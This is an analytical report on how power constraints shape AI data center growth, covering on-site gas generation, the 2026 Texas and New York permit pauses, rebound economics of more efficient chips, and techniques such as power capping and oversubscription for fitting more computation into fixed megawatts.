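| 2019–2025, top ten | Doubled every 9 months (2.5-fold a year) | Doubled every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) | 1.34-fold a year |
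| Since 2024, record site | Doubled every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) | Doubled every 10 months (2.3-fold a year) | 1.43-fold a year |

In the earlier period, power accounted for 69% of the doublings. Pilz and colleagues also found that the number of chips in a leading system and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Efficiency, measured as computation per watt, grew only 1.34-fold a year, so the power each chip needed must have grown about 1.2-fold a year.

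The two rows are not strictly comparable because the older study measured speed with 16-bit numbers and used the top ten systems, while Epoch AI's recent figures use 8-bit numbers and only the largest site. The recent computing trend also comes from ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data within their likely errors, the estimated growth in computing ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. If power grew exactly 2.3-fold a year, the annual change in compute per megawatt could have been anywhere from zero to more than a doubling.

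Most of the computing figures come from power figures, so dividing one by the other largely returns the chip efficiency that Epoch AI assumed. The 1.43 is therefore not an independent measurement of efficiency either. The two records can also belong to different sites.

Comparing actual machines gives a lower rate of improvement. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts, which with Epoch AI's overheads gives roughly 700–800 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The first Colossus opened with H100s in September 2024. Colossus 2 had about 1,180 H100e per megawatt in November 2026, an improvement of 1.2- to 1.3-fold a year. The true rate for the biggest sites is probably between 1.2- and 1.4-fold a year, depending on how recently the leader bought its chips. At that rate, most of the growth still comes from extra power.

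Plans for the next two years suggest that the power record may grow more slowly. The largest site that Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That would be growth of about 1.5-fold a year from Colossus 2 today, well below 2.3-fold. But Epoch AI includes only projects that have broken ground, and a developer who starts in early 2027 could still open a bigger site by the end of 2028. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030 if the older trend continued, and they expected power to be the main constraint on reaching that size.

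### Raising the limit with on-site generation

The most important way to raise a site's power limit without waiting for the grid is to generate electricity on site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply over half of new US data centers from 2028, and estimate that this will require more than 50 GW of equipment a year by 2029. Most of this equipment will burn natural gas.

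Developers mainly use three kinds of generator. In a gas turbine, hot gas from burning fuel spins blades. The largest turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each, but smaller ones are easier to get. Gas engines, from companies such as Wärtsilä and Bergen Engines, work like the engines in large ships. Fuel cells, which Bloom Energy makes, turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. This produces much less smog-forming pollution, which can make an air permit easier to get.

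SpaceX plans to power a $24 billion data center at Starbase in southern Texas with 35 gas turbines producing about 750 MW in total, or roughly 21 MW each (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). An owner can enlarge such a plant one turbine at a time, whereas a utility may have to build a new high-voltage line to supply more power.

Some of the 750 MW might not be available for computing. A site that relies entirely on its own power plant needs spare units for breakdowns and maintenance. If it kept five of its 35 turbines in reserve, for example, it could count on about 640 MW. A grid connection makes some of those spares unnecessary, which is one reason to combine grid and on-site power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposed sites are still fully off-grid but that mixed designs are becoming more common.

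A site that generates its own power no longer depends on the utility's study and transformers, but it needs a gas pipeline, an air permit and a place in the turbine maker's queue. Developers have therefore chosen places where these are easiest to get. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that many leading developers plan sites of 5 GW or more with their own generation in Texas, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get, but that only a few of the proposals at that scale look real.

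Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identifies 177 GW of gas plants that developers intend to build for their own data centers. The group estimates that by 2032 renewable sources will supply less than 20% of the energy from currently proposed dedicated generation. SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of generator orders by September. Even if all of those orders were for the gas plants the group identified, more than 100 GW of the plants would still have no generators on order.

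A site's power limit is easiest to raise where there is a gas pipeline, spare land and a cooperative regulator. The owner of such a site can add power in one or two years, within the life of a single set of chips. In a dense suburb with strict air-quality rules, the grid connection may remain the limit for a decade.

### When the law fixes the limit

A government can stop a site from raising its power limit even when the money and equipment are ready. Texas did this briefly in 2026. Its governor, Greg Abbott, had courted AI companies the year before but now faced a close election and growing anger over data centers in rural areas. In June he told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment built to serve them, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

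On August 3, Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the projects. The audit covered water use, cooling, tax breaks and owners. Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, reports that projects totaling as much as 474 GW were then seeking connections. ERCOT was days away from telling developers which of them qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group it would study together, and had planned to allocate power to that group by spring 2027. Officials thought that up to 200 GW might qualify and that developers would most likely build 65 GW of it by 2032.

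The order exposed about 300 large data centers to possible delays but did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). A pause on grid connections also cannot by itself stop a site that generates all its own power.

A second order, on September 21, also applied to those sites. Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until the audits were complete. The commission handles air permits for power plants and stormwater permits for construction sites, so a developer could need its approval with or without a grid connection. In October, two advocacy groups found that the commission's automated filing system had let some construction permits through. The commission then suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper.

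Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished collecting information. By November 16 the commission was issuing permits again after a pause of about eight weeks, and the air permit for SpaceX's 35 turbines was among the first. ERCOT had received responses from 433 of the 465 projects it contacted and planned to publish its findings on December 10, a week before regulators were due to discuss them.

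Eight weeks is short compared with the wait for a transformer, but a longer stop may follow. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to block "any new permits" until the legislature passes protections for residents, though she has since tried to reassure businesses. Once she takes office on January 19, 2027, she can replace Abbott's orders with her own. Mesa notes that laws passed in the spring would generally take effect on September 1, so a moratorium lasting until then would run more than seven months. Texas has 15 of the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state.

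New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted for up to a year new ones that need more than 50 MW, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). State lawmakers wanted stricter and more lasting rules, and by December 2 a bill to impose them was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

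Other states may follow. By July, legislators in fourteen of them had introduced bills to restrict new data centers. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the November race for governor after campaigning for a statewide pause.

State pauses limit particular places more than the industry as a whole, since a company can build elsewhere. Proposals were already shifting away from North America before the first pause. By Uptime Institute's count, the region's share of the power in newly proposed sites above 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. A lasting freeze across many states would limit the industry more, and its effect on AI computation would depend heavily on how much more efficient chips became in the meantime.

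The orders in New York and Texas stopped approvals for new projects but let data centers already in operation keep the power they had. Where such a pause lasts, existing power connections become more valuable, and so do chips that do more computing per watt.

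## Why efficiency gains leave a power-limited site the same size

Suppose the owner of a working data center can replace its chips with new ones that do twice as much computation per unit of energy. The owner could do the same work as before with half the power, or use all the power and do twice the work. At a power-limited site, the owner will do twice the work if three things are true:

1. Power is the binding constraint, so the owner would already run more chips if the site had more megawatts.
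2. The extra computation is still worth its full cost after the gain, including the cost of the chips.
3. The owner can buy the better chips and install them under the same power limit.

Under these conditions, any unused megawatt could run chips that earn more than they cost, so the owner adds chips until the site reaches its power limit again. The site then draws as much power as before but does twice as much computation.

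Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives a formula for the work a constant power supply can do as efficiency improves:

Total computation = one year's computation at the starting efficiency × (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)

Here t is time in years and β is the number of efficiency doublings per year. Hardware that improves by 40% a year has a β of about 0.49. At that rate, a site does as much work in five years as its original chips would do in 13. The formula assumes continuous upgrades, so an owner who replaces chips every few years would gain less.

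### Rebound and backfire

Economists call the lost part of an expected energy saving rebound:

Rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

The expected saving assumes that people keep using the same amount of the service. If efficiency doubles at a 100 MW site, the expected saving is 50 MW. If the owner adds some computation and ends up drawing 80 MW, the site saves only 20 MW. The other 30 MW is 60% of the expected saving, so rebound is 60%. If the site goes back to 100 MW, it saves nothing and rebound is 100%. Rebound would be 140% if power use rose to 120 MW.

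Rebound above 100% is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient coal engines had increased total coal use (Wiesner, O'Neill et al., *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, 2025). Backfire cannot happen at a single site while its power limit holds, because the site has no more power to draw, but it can happen across an industry that builds more sites.

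Rebound across whole economies is usually partial. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a model in which a 5% efficiency gain in every sector cuts energy use by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 30% and 50% respectively. A similar exercise for Spain gave 87%. These figures depend on how consumers and businesses respond to lower costs, whereas rebound at a power-limited site is 100% because of the power limit.

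### Why price explains so little

Energy is a small part of the cost of AI computation, so saving energy does not make computation much cheaper. The usual explanation for rebound, that people buy more of a service when efficiency makes it cheaper, therefore applies only weakly here.

In Epoch AI's model, a typical 1 GW site owned by a US hyperscaler costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, including chips and buildings. Epoch assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71% of capacity. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $0.59 million per megawatt a year, or 7% of the total.

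The cost of one unit of computation is:

p = k + e/g

Here k is the capital cost, e is the energy cost at today's efficiency, and g is efficiency relative to today. Suppose energy is 10% of the cost, slightly more than in Epoch AI's model. If p starts at 1, then k is 0.9 and e is 0.1. Doubling g halves the energy cost to 0.05, so if k stays the same, p falls by only 5%, to 0.95.

The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity of 2, demand is proportional to 1/p²:

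Demand = 1 / 0.95² = 1.108

Unconstrained power use = 1.108 / 2 = 0.554

Customers want about 11% more computation, and the new chips can supply the larger total with about 45% less power than before. The rebound from price alone is therefore 11%. With k unchanged, the elasticity would have to be about 13.5 for the lower price to bring power use back to its old level.

A site's unconstrained power use is how much its owner would use if any amount were available at ordinary prices. At a power-limited site, this starts above the limit. Doubling efficiency multiplies it by 0.554, so the site stays full only if unconstrained use was at least about 1.8 times the limit (1/0.554). If the owner of a 100 MW site would have liked to use 200 MW, doubling efficiency cuts that to 111 MW and the site stays full. If the owner would have liked 150 MW, unconstrained use falls to 83 MW and 17 MW go unused.

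Prices are another way to check whether demand exceeds what sites can supply, because customers would then bid up the price of computation. With an elasticity of 2, demand at 1.8 times the limit corresponds to a price about 34% above full cost. Anthropic's implied revenue of tens of millions of dollars per megawatt is well above the $8.5 million in Epoch AI's model. However, that revenue also has to pay for staff and research, and the average is a poor guide to what one more megawatt would earn.

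Morgan Stanley forecasts that US developers will have a third less electricity than they need, which implies demand of 1.5 times supply. That is below the threshold, so a sudden doubling of efficiency with no change in k would end the shortage. But at 40% a year, efficiency takes about two years to double. Power would stay scarce if demand grew by at least 20% over that time for reasons other than efficiency. AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster than that.

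The threshold applies when the whole industry upgrades. If only one small site doubles its output, the market price of computation hardly changes, so its owner can sell the extra computation much more easily.

### When new chips also cut capital costs

The assumption that k stays the same is unrealistic, because new chips usually do more computation per dollar as well as per watt. The effect on power use can be large:

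| Elasticity | Change in k | New unit cost | Change in unconstrained power use | Limit binds afterwards if earlier demand was at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.95 | −47% | 1.9 times the limit |
| 2 | None | 0.95 | −45% | 1.8 times the limit |
| 1 | Falls by half | 0.50 | None | 1.0 times the limit |
| 2 | Falls by 27% | 0.71 | None | 1.0 times the limit |
| 2 | Falls by half | 0.50 | +100% | 0.5 times the limit |

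In the last row, power use would double if developers could get the electricity. A site that was using half its available power before the new chips arrived would then use all of it.

Epoch AI's cost model gives a rough idea of how costs have changed. The yearly cost per megawatt was $10.8 million in the earlier version, based on H100 servers, and is $8.5 million in the current version, based on GB200 servers. Compute per megawatt rose about 1.5-fold between the two, from about 785 H100e to 1,210, so the yearly cost of one H100e roughly halved, from about $13,800 to $7,000. With an elasticity of 2, unconstrained power use would have risen about 2.5-fold.

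Some of that drop in cost came from Epoch AI enlarging the modeled site tenfold and updating other prices, not from the chips. Even so, the drop suggests that falling capital costs increase demand far more than electricity savings do.

More efficient chips also reduce k at new sites by spreading the cost of buildings and cooling over more computation. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for things other than IT hardware.

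### The rising value of a megawatt

An efficiency gain also changes how much a developer will pay for power. If P is the market price of one unit of computation, the most an owner can pay for energy without losing money is:

Break-even energy price = g × (P − k)

Suppose a unit of computation sells for 1.5, as it might during a power shortage, and normally costs 1 to produce, including 0.1 for energy. The owner can then pay up to 0.6 for that energy without losing money. The next table shows what happens when efficiency doubles and the elasticity is 2.

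| Situation | P | k | Break-even energy price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1.50 | 0.90 | 6 times normal |
| One site upgrades | 1.50 | 0.90 | 12 times normal |
| Every site upgrades | 1.06 | 0.90 | 3 times normal |
| Every site upgrades and k halves | 1.06 | 0.45 | 12 times normal |

Each megawatt brings in more revenue in all three upgrade cases. But if every site upgrades and chips get no cheaper per unit of computation, the price of computation falls and most of the revenue goes toward paying for the extra chips. Power then becomes less valuable to developers. It becomes more valuable if capital costs also fall, or if only a few sites have the new chips.

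Developers who earn more from each megawatt can afford more expensive ways of getting power. In Epoch AI's model, tripling the price of electricity would add only about 14% to a site's yearly cost.

A 100% rebound at each site can become backfire (rebound above 100%) across the industry if efficiency gains also lead developers to build more capacity. Suppose a fleet of sites draws 1,000 MW and efficiency doubles. The expected saving is 500 MW, but the existing sites still draw 1,000 MW. If the higher value of power also leads developers to build 100 MW that they would not otherwise have built, the fleet draws 1,100 MW and rebound is 120%.

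AI data center capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* cites an IEA figure of about 485 million MWh for all data centers in 2025, a third of it used by AI-focused ones. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an IEA projection of 945 million MWh for all data centers by 2030. Developers would have built many of these sites even without more efficient chips, so the growth alone does not show that efficiency gains increased total energy use, an effect called backfire.

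### When demand, chips or money run short

A site can need less power if demand for computation grows more slowly than efficiency. If efficiency doubles but customers want only 20% more computation, a fully used 100 MW site needs only 60 MW. Demand for computing may have leveled off like this before. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that US spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. That share then shrank for years even though computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one.

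Wiesner and colleagues argue that AI models that reason through problems step by step have no such saturation point, because more computation keeps improving their answers. Better answers make the extra computation useful, but not necessarily worth its cost. In an example from Lu, doubling the computation for training cuts a model's avoidable prediction error by only about 4%. That gain may be worth billions of dollars to a company competing for the best model, but little to a customer whose chatbot already works well.

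Demand currently seems far from saturated. Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that even this year's higher spending would leave the company unable to meet demand.

A new site with too few chips leaves some of its power unused, but an existing site can stay full by keeping some of its old chips running. Suppose the owner of a 1 GW site full of GB200s can get only 150,000 Rubin chips, which together draw about 658 MW including overheads. The owner could use the other 342 MW to run old chips. The site would then reach about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, compared with 2 million after a complete refit, and its power draw would not change.

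Capital is scarce, and Epoch AI estimates that filling a gigawatt of data center capacity with new servers costs around $30 billion. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* treats financing as a possible limit on AI's growth, alongside hardware and electricity, and considers booms lasting two, five, and eight or more years.

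A company with a fixed budget for computation behaves as if its elasticity were 1. If doubling efficiency cuts its cost per unit of computation by 5%, it can buy about 5% more computation and needs 47% less power, so it would plan smaller sites. The owner of an existing site who cannot afford new chips may keep the old ones, leaving power and computation unchanged.

A constant power draw is weak evidence that an owner has turned an efficiency gain into more computation. The site may be running a mix of old and new chips, or the owner may not have replaced any.

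### Do better algorithms have the same effect?

Better chips do more operations per unit of energy, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result, so the owner of a power-limited site can get more useful work from the same megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, has fallen by about a factor of three each year.

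A more efficient algorithm requires no new chips, so the owner can adopt it without waiting for deliveries or raising billions of dollars. It saves capital as well as energy, because each chip produces more results. In the cost formula, halving the operations per result has the same effect as halving both k and e, so the cost of a result falls by half rather than by 5%.

This makes it much easier for demand to absorb the gain. With an elasticity of 2, customers want four times as many results, and each takes half as many operations, so total computation doubles. When the gain comes from a better algorithm, any elasticity above 1 increases the demand for computation and power.

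In an essay, Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect this response. Better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, because the same computation produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper relative to human labor, which could lead businesses to buy much more of it. Epoch AI warns against relying on the Jevons paradox as an analogy, because the rebound in use differs greatly between markets. Better fuel economy, for example, has tended to save drivers money without greatly increasing fuel use.

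Some algorithmic advances make large sites especially valuable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research that found the largest advances historically needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Other techniques mainly help people copy existing capabilities cheaply. For example, distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can reduce the need for large sites if customers are content with the small model.

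### What research on AI rebound has measured

The case for rebound in AI rests more on argument than on measurement. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025), a widely cited conceptual paper, argues that the debate over AI's environmental impact pays too little attention to the Jevons paradox. Wiesner and colleagues also offer an argument rather than an estimate. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which cheaper AI leads people to adopt more complex agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Each task then uses more computation, in addition to any increase in the number of tasks.

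*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examined sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix. The reports described efficiency improvements alongside plans for further growth, and none offered a credible cap on total demand. This is good evidence about the companies' intentions, but it does not show how much they would have grown without those improvements.

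Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the energy used to train 234 AI models. They found that training energy rose exponentially over about a decade even though chips became far more efficient, and that models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy. For 131 of the models, they calculated total chip time by multiplying the number of chips by the training time. For the other 103, they divided the total training computation by 27% of the chip's peak speed, a rate they derived from models with better data.

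The study describes this pattern as consistent with rebound, but the same pattern would appear if better chips and larger budgets had arrived over the same years without either causing the other. The study shows that efficiency gains did not stop energy use from growing, but not that they caused the growth.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came closer to measuring the response to price. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models, to compare companies offering the same open model at different prices. Their preferred estimate of the price elasticity of demand was 1.11. At that elasticity, an algorithm that halved the cost of AI would increase the demand for computation by about 8%.

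Even that figure is probably too high for the whole market, because a customer can easily switch to a cheaper supplier without using more AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run, but accept that one could appear over several years as businesses find more uses for AI. For better chips with k unchanged, an elasticity of 1.11 would raise the threshold for a binding power limit from 1.8 to 1.9 times the limit.

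Other papers more directly attribute rising demand to efficiency gains. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) says that DeepSeek's cheap model led to "an explosion of demand" after its release in January 2025, but demand was already growing quickly. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms of environmental harm from AI and cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI rose despite large efficiency gains. Raza and colleagues also describe rebound in AI, but concede that causal effects "cannot yet be firmly established".

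The missing figure is an estimate of how much computation would have grown without the efficiency gain. Wiesner and colleagues report that the world's data centers did 550% more computation in 2018 than in 2010 while using only 6% more electricity, so each unit of computation took about a sixth as much energy. Rebound was zero if computation would have grown just as much without the gain, and 107% if it would not have grown at all. The published totals are consistent with either value or anything in between.

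Those years may also be a poor guide to the present. Much of the earlier saving came from moving work out of inefficient company data centers and into hyperscale ones. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI companies already use hyperscale data centers, so they cannot make that saving.

Jonathan Koomey, a longtime researcher of computing's energy use, has criticized exaggerated claims about rebound for years. In *Everyone makes mistakes on the rebound*, Cullenward and Koomey write that headlines wrongly announce the failure of energy efficiency about once a decade, and trace one such episode to a badly flawed study. In *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, Koomey (2026) says nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower overall energy use, and calls for measurements before and after companies deploy new AI systems.

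A power-limited site avoids much of this difficulty because its old chips would have kept using all the available power. The owner could test the claim by comparing chip counts and electricity meter readings from before and after a refit.

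## How more computation is fitted into the same megawatts

An owner with a fixed power supply can get more computation by installing newer chips, spending less power on cooling, running more chips at lower speeds, or letting racks share power that would otherwise go unused. Newer chips give the largest gain. Replacing NVIDIA's H100s with its Vera Rubin systems raises peak 8-bit speed per megawatt about 3.6-fold, while each of the other methods typically adds between a few percent and 40%.

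### Newer chips

Manufacturers' specifications show how many chips 100 MW of IT power can run. An NVIDIA H100 server with eight chips draws at most 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for equipment outside the server brings this to about 1,450 watts. NVIDIA's design guide for the GB200 gives 2,083 watts per chip, which already includes that equipment. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack of 72 chips. Adding the same 14% gives about 3,590 watts per chip.

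| In 100 MW of IT power | H100 | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1,450 W | 2,080 W | 3,590 W |
| Number of chips | 68,800 | 48,000 | 27,800 |
| H100e per chip | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Total H100e | 68,800 | 121,000 | 246,000 |
| H100e per megawatt | 690 | 1,210 | 2,460 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (10^18 FLOP/s) | 68 | 120 | 111 |
| Memory bandwidth (10^15 bytes/s) | 230 | 384 | 534 |

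The number of chips falls by 60% while computing capacity rises 3.6-fold. Customers began receiving H100s in late 2022 and Vera Rubin systems in the second half of 2026, so the improvement is about 38% a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 40%.

The Vera Rubin column is the least certain. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* gives a range starting at about 190 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW. The 100 MW total could therefore be anywhere from 233,000 H100e at 240 kW per rack to 294,000 at 190 kW. The H100 column depends on the 14%, and would be about 785 H100e per megawatt without it.

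The doubling of peak speed per megawatt from GB200 to Vera Rubin also depends on the number format. SemiAnalysis agrees with NVIDIA that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers it is only 1.6 times as fast, and each chip needs about 1.7 times the power. A company that trains with 16-bit numbers would therefore gain little or no peak speed by replacing its GB200s within the same megawatts.

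In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) calculated that a real site with 150 MW of IT power could hold 108,000 H100s or 74,000 GB200s at full power. Together, the GB200s would train models 1.7 times as fast as the H100s, almost the same as the 1.8-fold increase in the table.

With each GB200 limited to 960 watts, the site could hold 86,000 of them and train models 1.9 times as fast as with H100s. Meta installed about 83,000. The training speeds come from Meta's simulations. Both GB200 plans also assumed 8% more usable IT power from the same electrical equipment, so a small part of the gain comes from that extra power rather than from the chips.

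### Less power for cooling and conversion

Lower overhead raises the share of a site's power that reaches the computers. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. At a site limited to 100 MW in total, that change would raise IT power by 14%, from 80 to 91 MW. A gain that large can't be repeated, because eliminating the remaining overhead (a PUE of 1.0) would add only another 10%.

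Most of the improvement comes from warmer cooling water. Vera Rubin racks can take in water at 45°C, which is hotter than the outside air in most places, so fans can often cool it without chillers. Chillers use much more electricity because they pump heat from a cold place to a warmer one.

Even with an average PUE of 1.1, a data center can't run more chips year-round on power that its chillers need each summer. NVIDIA suggests building the electrical system so that computers can use that power for the rest of the year. The operator would then have to slow the computers during heat waves.

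Meta has already moved some power from cooling to computers. Each main switchboard at its 150 MW site can deliver about 3 MW. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of computers on each board but now plans for 2.7 MW, leaving 0.3 MW for cooling. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling exceeded its planned share for short periods in the summer of 2025, so giving computers 8% more power reduced the safety margin.

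Better power conversion also saves electricity. Computers run on direct current, but most data centers distribute alternating current. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and Jo, 2026) explains that the electricity must therefore pass through several converters, each of which wastes some of it. Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA's Vision for AI Factories* (2025) reports that Wade Vinson, an NVIDIA data center engineer, expected better power equipment to increase usable computing by 3–6% over two chip generations.

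### Slower chips, but more of them

A chip's power use rises faster than its speed, because running faster also requires a higher voltage. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data, when a faster processor would not help. Limiting a chip's power therefore slows it by a smaller percentage than the power saved, and the owner can use the savings to run more chips:

Site speed = IT power × (speed per chip / IT power per chip)

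Ardestani and colleagues calculated the effect for Meta's GB200s:

| Power limit per chip | Speed per chip | Number of chips that fit | Training speed of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | about 115% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | about 120% | 106% |

Cutting chip power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts makes room for only 15% more chips, rather than 20%, because each new chip also needs memory, networking and other parts whose power use does not fall. Below about 1,000 watts, the chip's memory also slows, and at 800 watts it delivers 15% less data per second.

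Meta planned to limit each chip to 960 watts, then raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring how much power the racks drew. The increase made training 2–3% faster. The original limit is good evidence that power was the binding constraint, because Meta planned to buy 16% more chips than it would have run at full power for only 11% more training speed. That would have made little sense if it could have had more electricity instead.

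Limiting chips' power works less well for some kinds of training than for others. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, made 131 training runs on NVIDIA H200 chips with power limits from 200 to 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost. The median ratio was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for each piece of text. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, the median was 1.43 in pretraining and 2.10 in fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model.

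Any ratio above 1 saves energy per unit of work, but a power-limited site needs a higher one because chips use only part of its IT power. Under Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74, a 10% cut in chip power reduces IT power by only 5.7%. The site comes out ahead only if the cut costs less than 5.7% of each chip's speed:

Slower chips pay if (% chip power saved / % speed lost) > (IT power per chip / chip power)

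The ratio must therefore be above 1.74. Meta's reduction to 1,000 watts has a ratio of 3.3, well above that, but the median dense model on an H200 would lose speed overall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the H200, because Colangelo and colleagues averaged over very deep cuts as well as mild ones. They also warn against comparing ratios between chip generations. They work for Emerald AI, the power-management software company that Varun Sivaram runs.

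Slower chips are better suited to inference, which means running finished models for users. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time and spends much of that time fetching data from memory. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that limiting a 700-watt H100 to 400 watts did not slow token generation. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) adjusted the power limit separately for reading prompts and writing answers. On a standard workload, this produced 18–22% more tokens per megawatt within the required response times, compared with 11–12% for the chip vendor's power-saving setting.

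NVIDIA says its power management software can fit up to 30% more GPUs into a 500 MW site, but computation may increase by less. In Meta's calculation, 20% more chips increased training speed by only 6%.

*The Joule Point* (2026) concludes that an owner with plenty of electricity but little money should run chips near full power. It also notes that cloud customers pay by the hour, not by the watt, so they want each rented chip to run as fast as possible, even when the site as a whole would produce more computation by running its chips slower.

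### Sharing unused power between racks

An operator who reserves enough electricity for every rack to draw its maximum at once usually has some left over. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes how cloud companies use this surplus. If rows of servers consistently draw less than their allowance, the operator installs extra rows on the same supply. When total demand approaches the limit, software slows some servers before a circuit breaker trips.

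Large companies were connecting extra equipment before the AI boom. According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), Google reported gains of 9–25%, and Microsoft's Azure raised the amount of extra equipment it could safely connect from about 6% to 12%.

NVIDIA now sells a similar system for AI, called DSX MaxLPS. In NVIDIA's inference tests, MaxLPS cut the power reserved for each GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW, enough to fit 39% more racks within the same power. For Vera Rubin racks, it cut the reserve from 136 to 101 kW, enough for 35% more. Server makers list 190–240 kW for a Vera Rubin rack, so NVIDIA's 136 kW baseline was evidently already well below the rack's full rating.

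NVIDIA projects that owners can run up to 40% more Rubin GPUs on the same site power by combining MaxLPS with careful planning. Adding this to the 30% it promises from running chips more slowly would count some savings twice, because MaxLPS also adjusts how much power each chip uses.

NVIDIA also advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site, or about 354,000 H100e. Supermicro's design fits 1,152 of them in 5 MW, which scales to about 23,000 GPUs, or 204,000 H100e, in 100 MW. NVIDIA calculates its total by multiplying each chip's full peak speed by 40,000. But in its example of a 100 MW site, about 60 MW reaches the AI workload, which leaves 1,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the server. The GPU's lower default power setting is already 1,800 watts, so the 40,000 GPUs could not all run at that setting at once.

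Training offers less spare power to share. *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that training uses almost all the power reserved for it, whereas inference leaves plenty unused. The thousands of chips in a large training run also do similar work at about the same time and must wait for one another, so slowing one rack to protect a circuit can delay the whole run. NVIDIA therefore expects sites that start mainly with training to install fewer racks at first and add more as they shift to inference.

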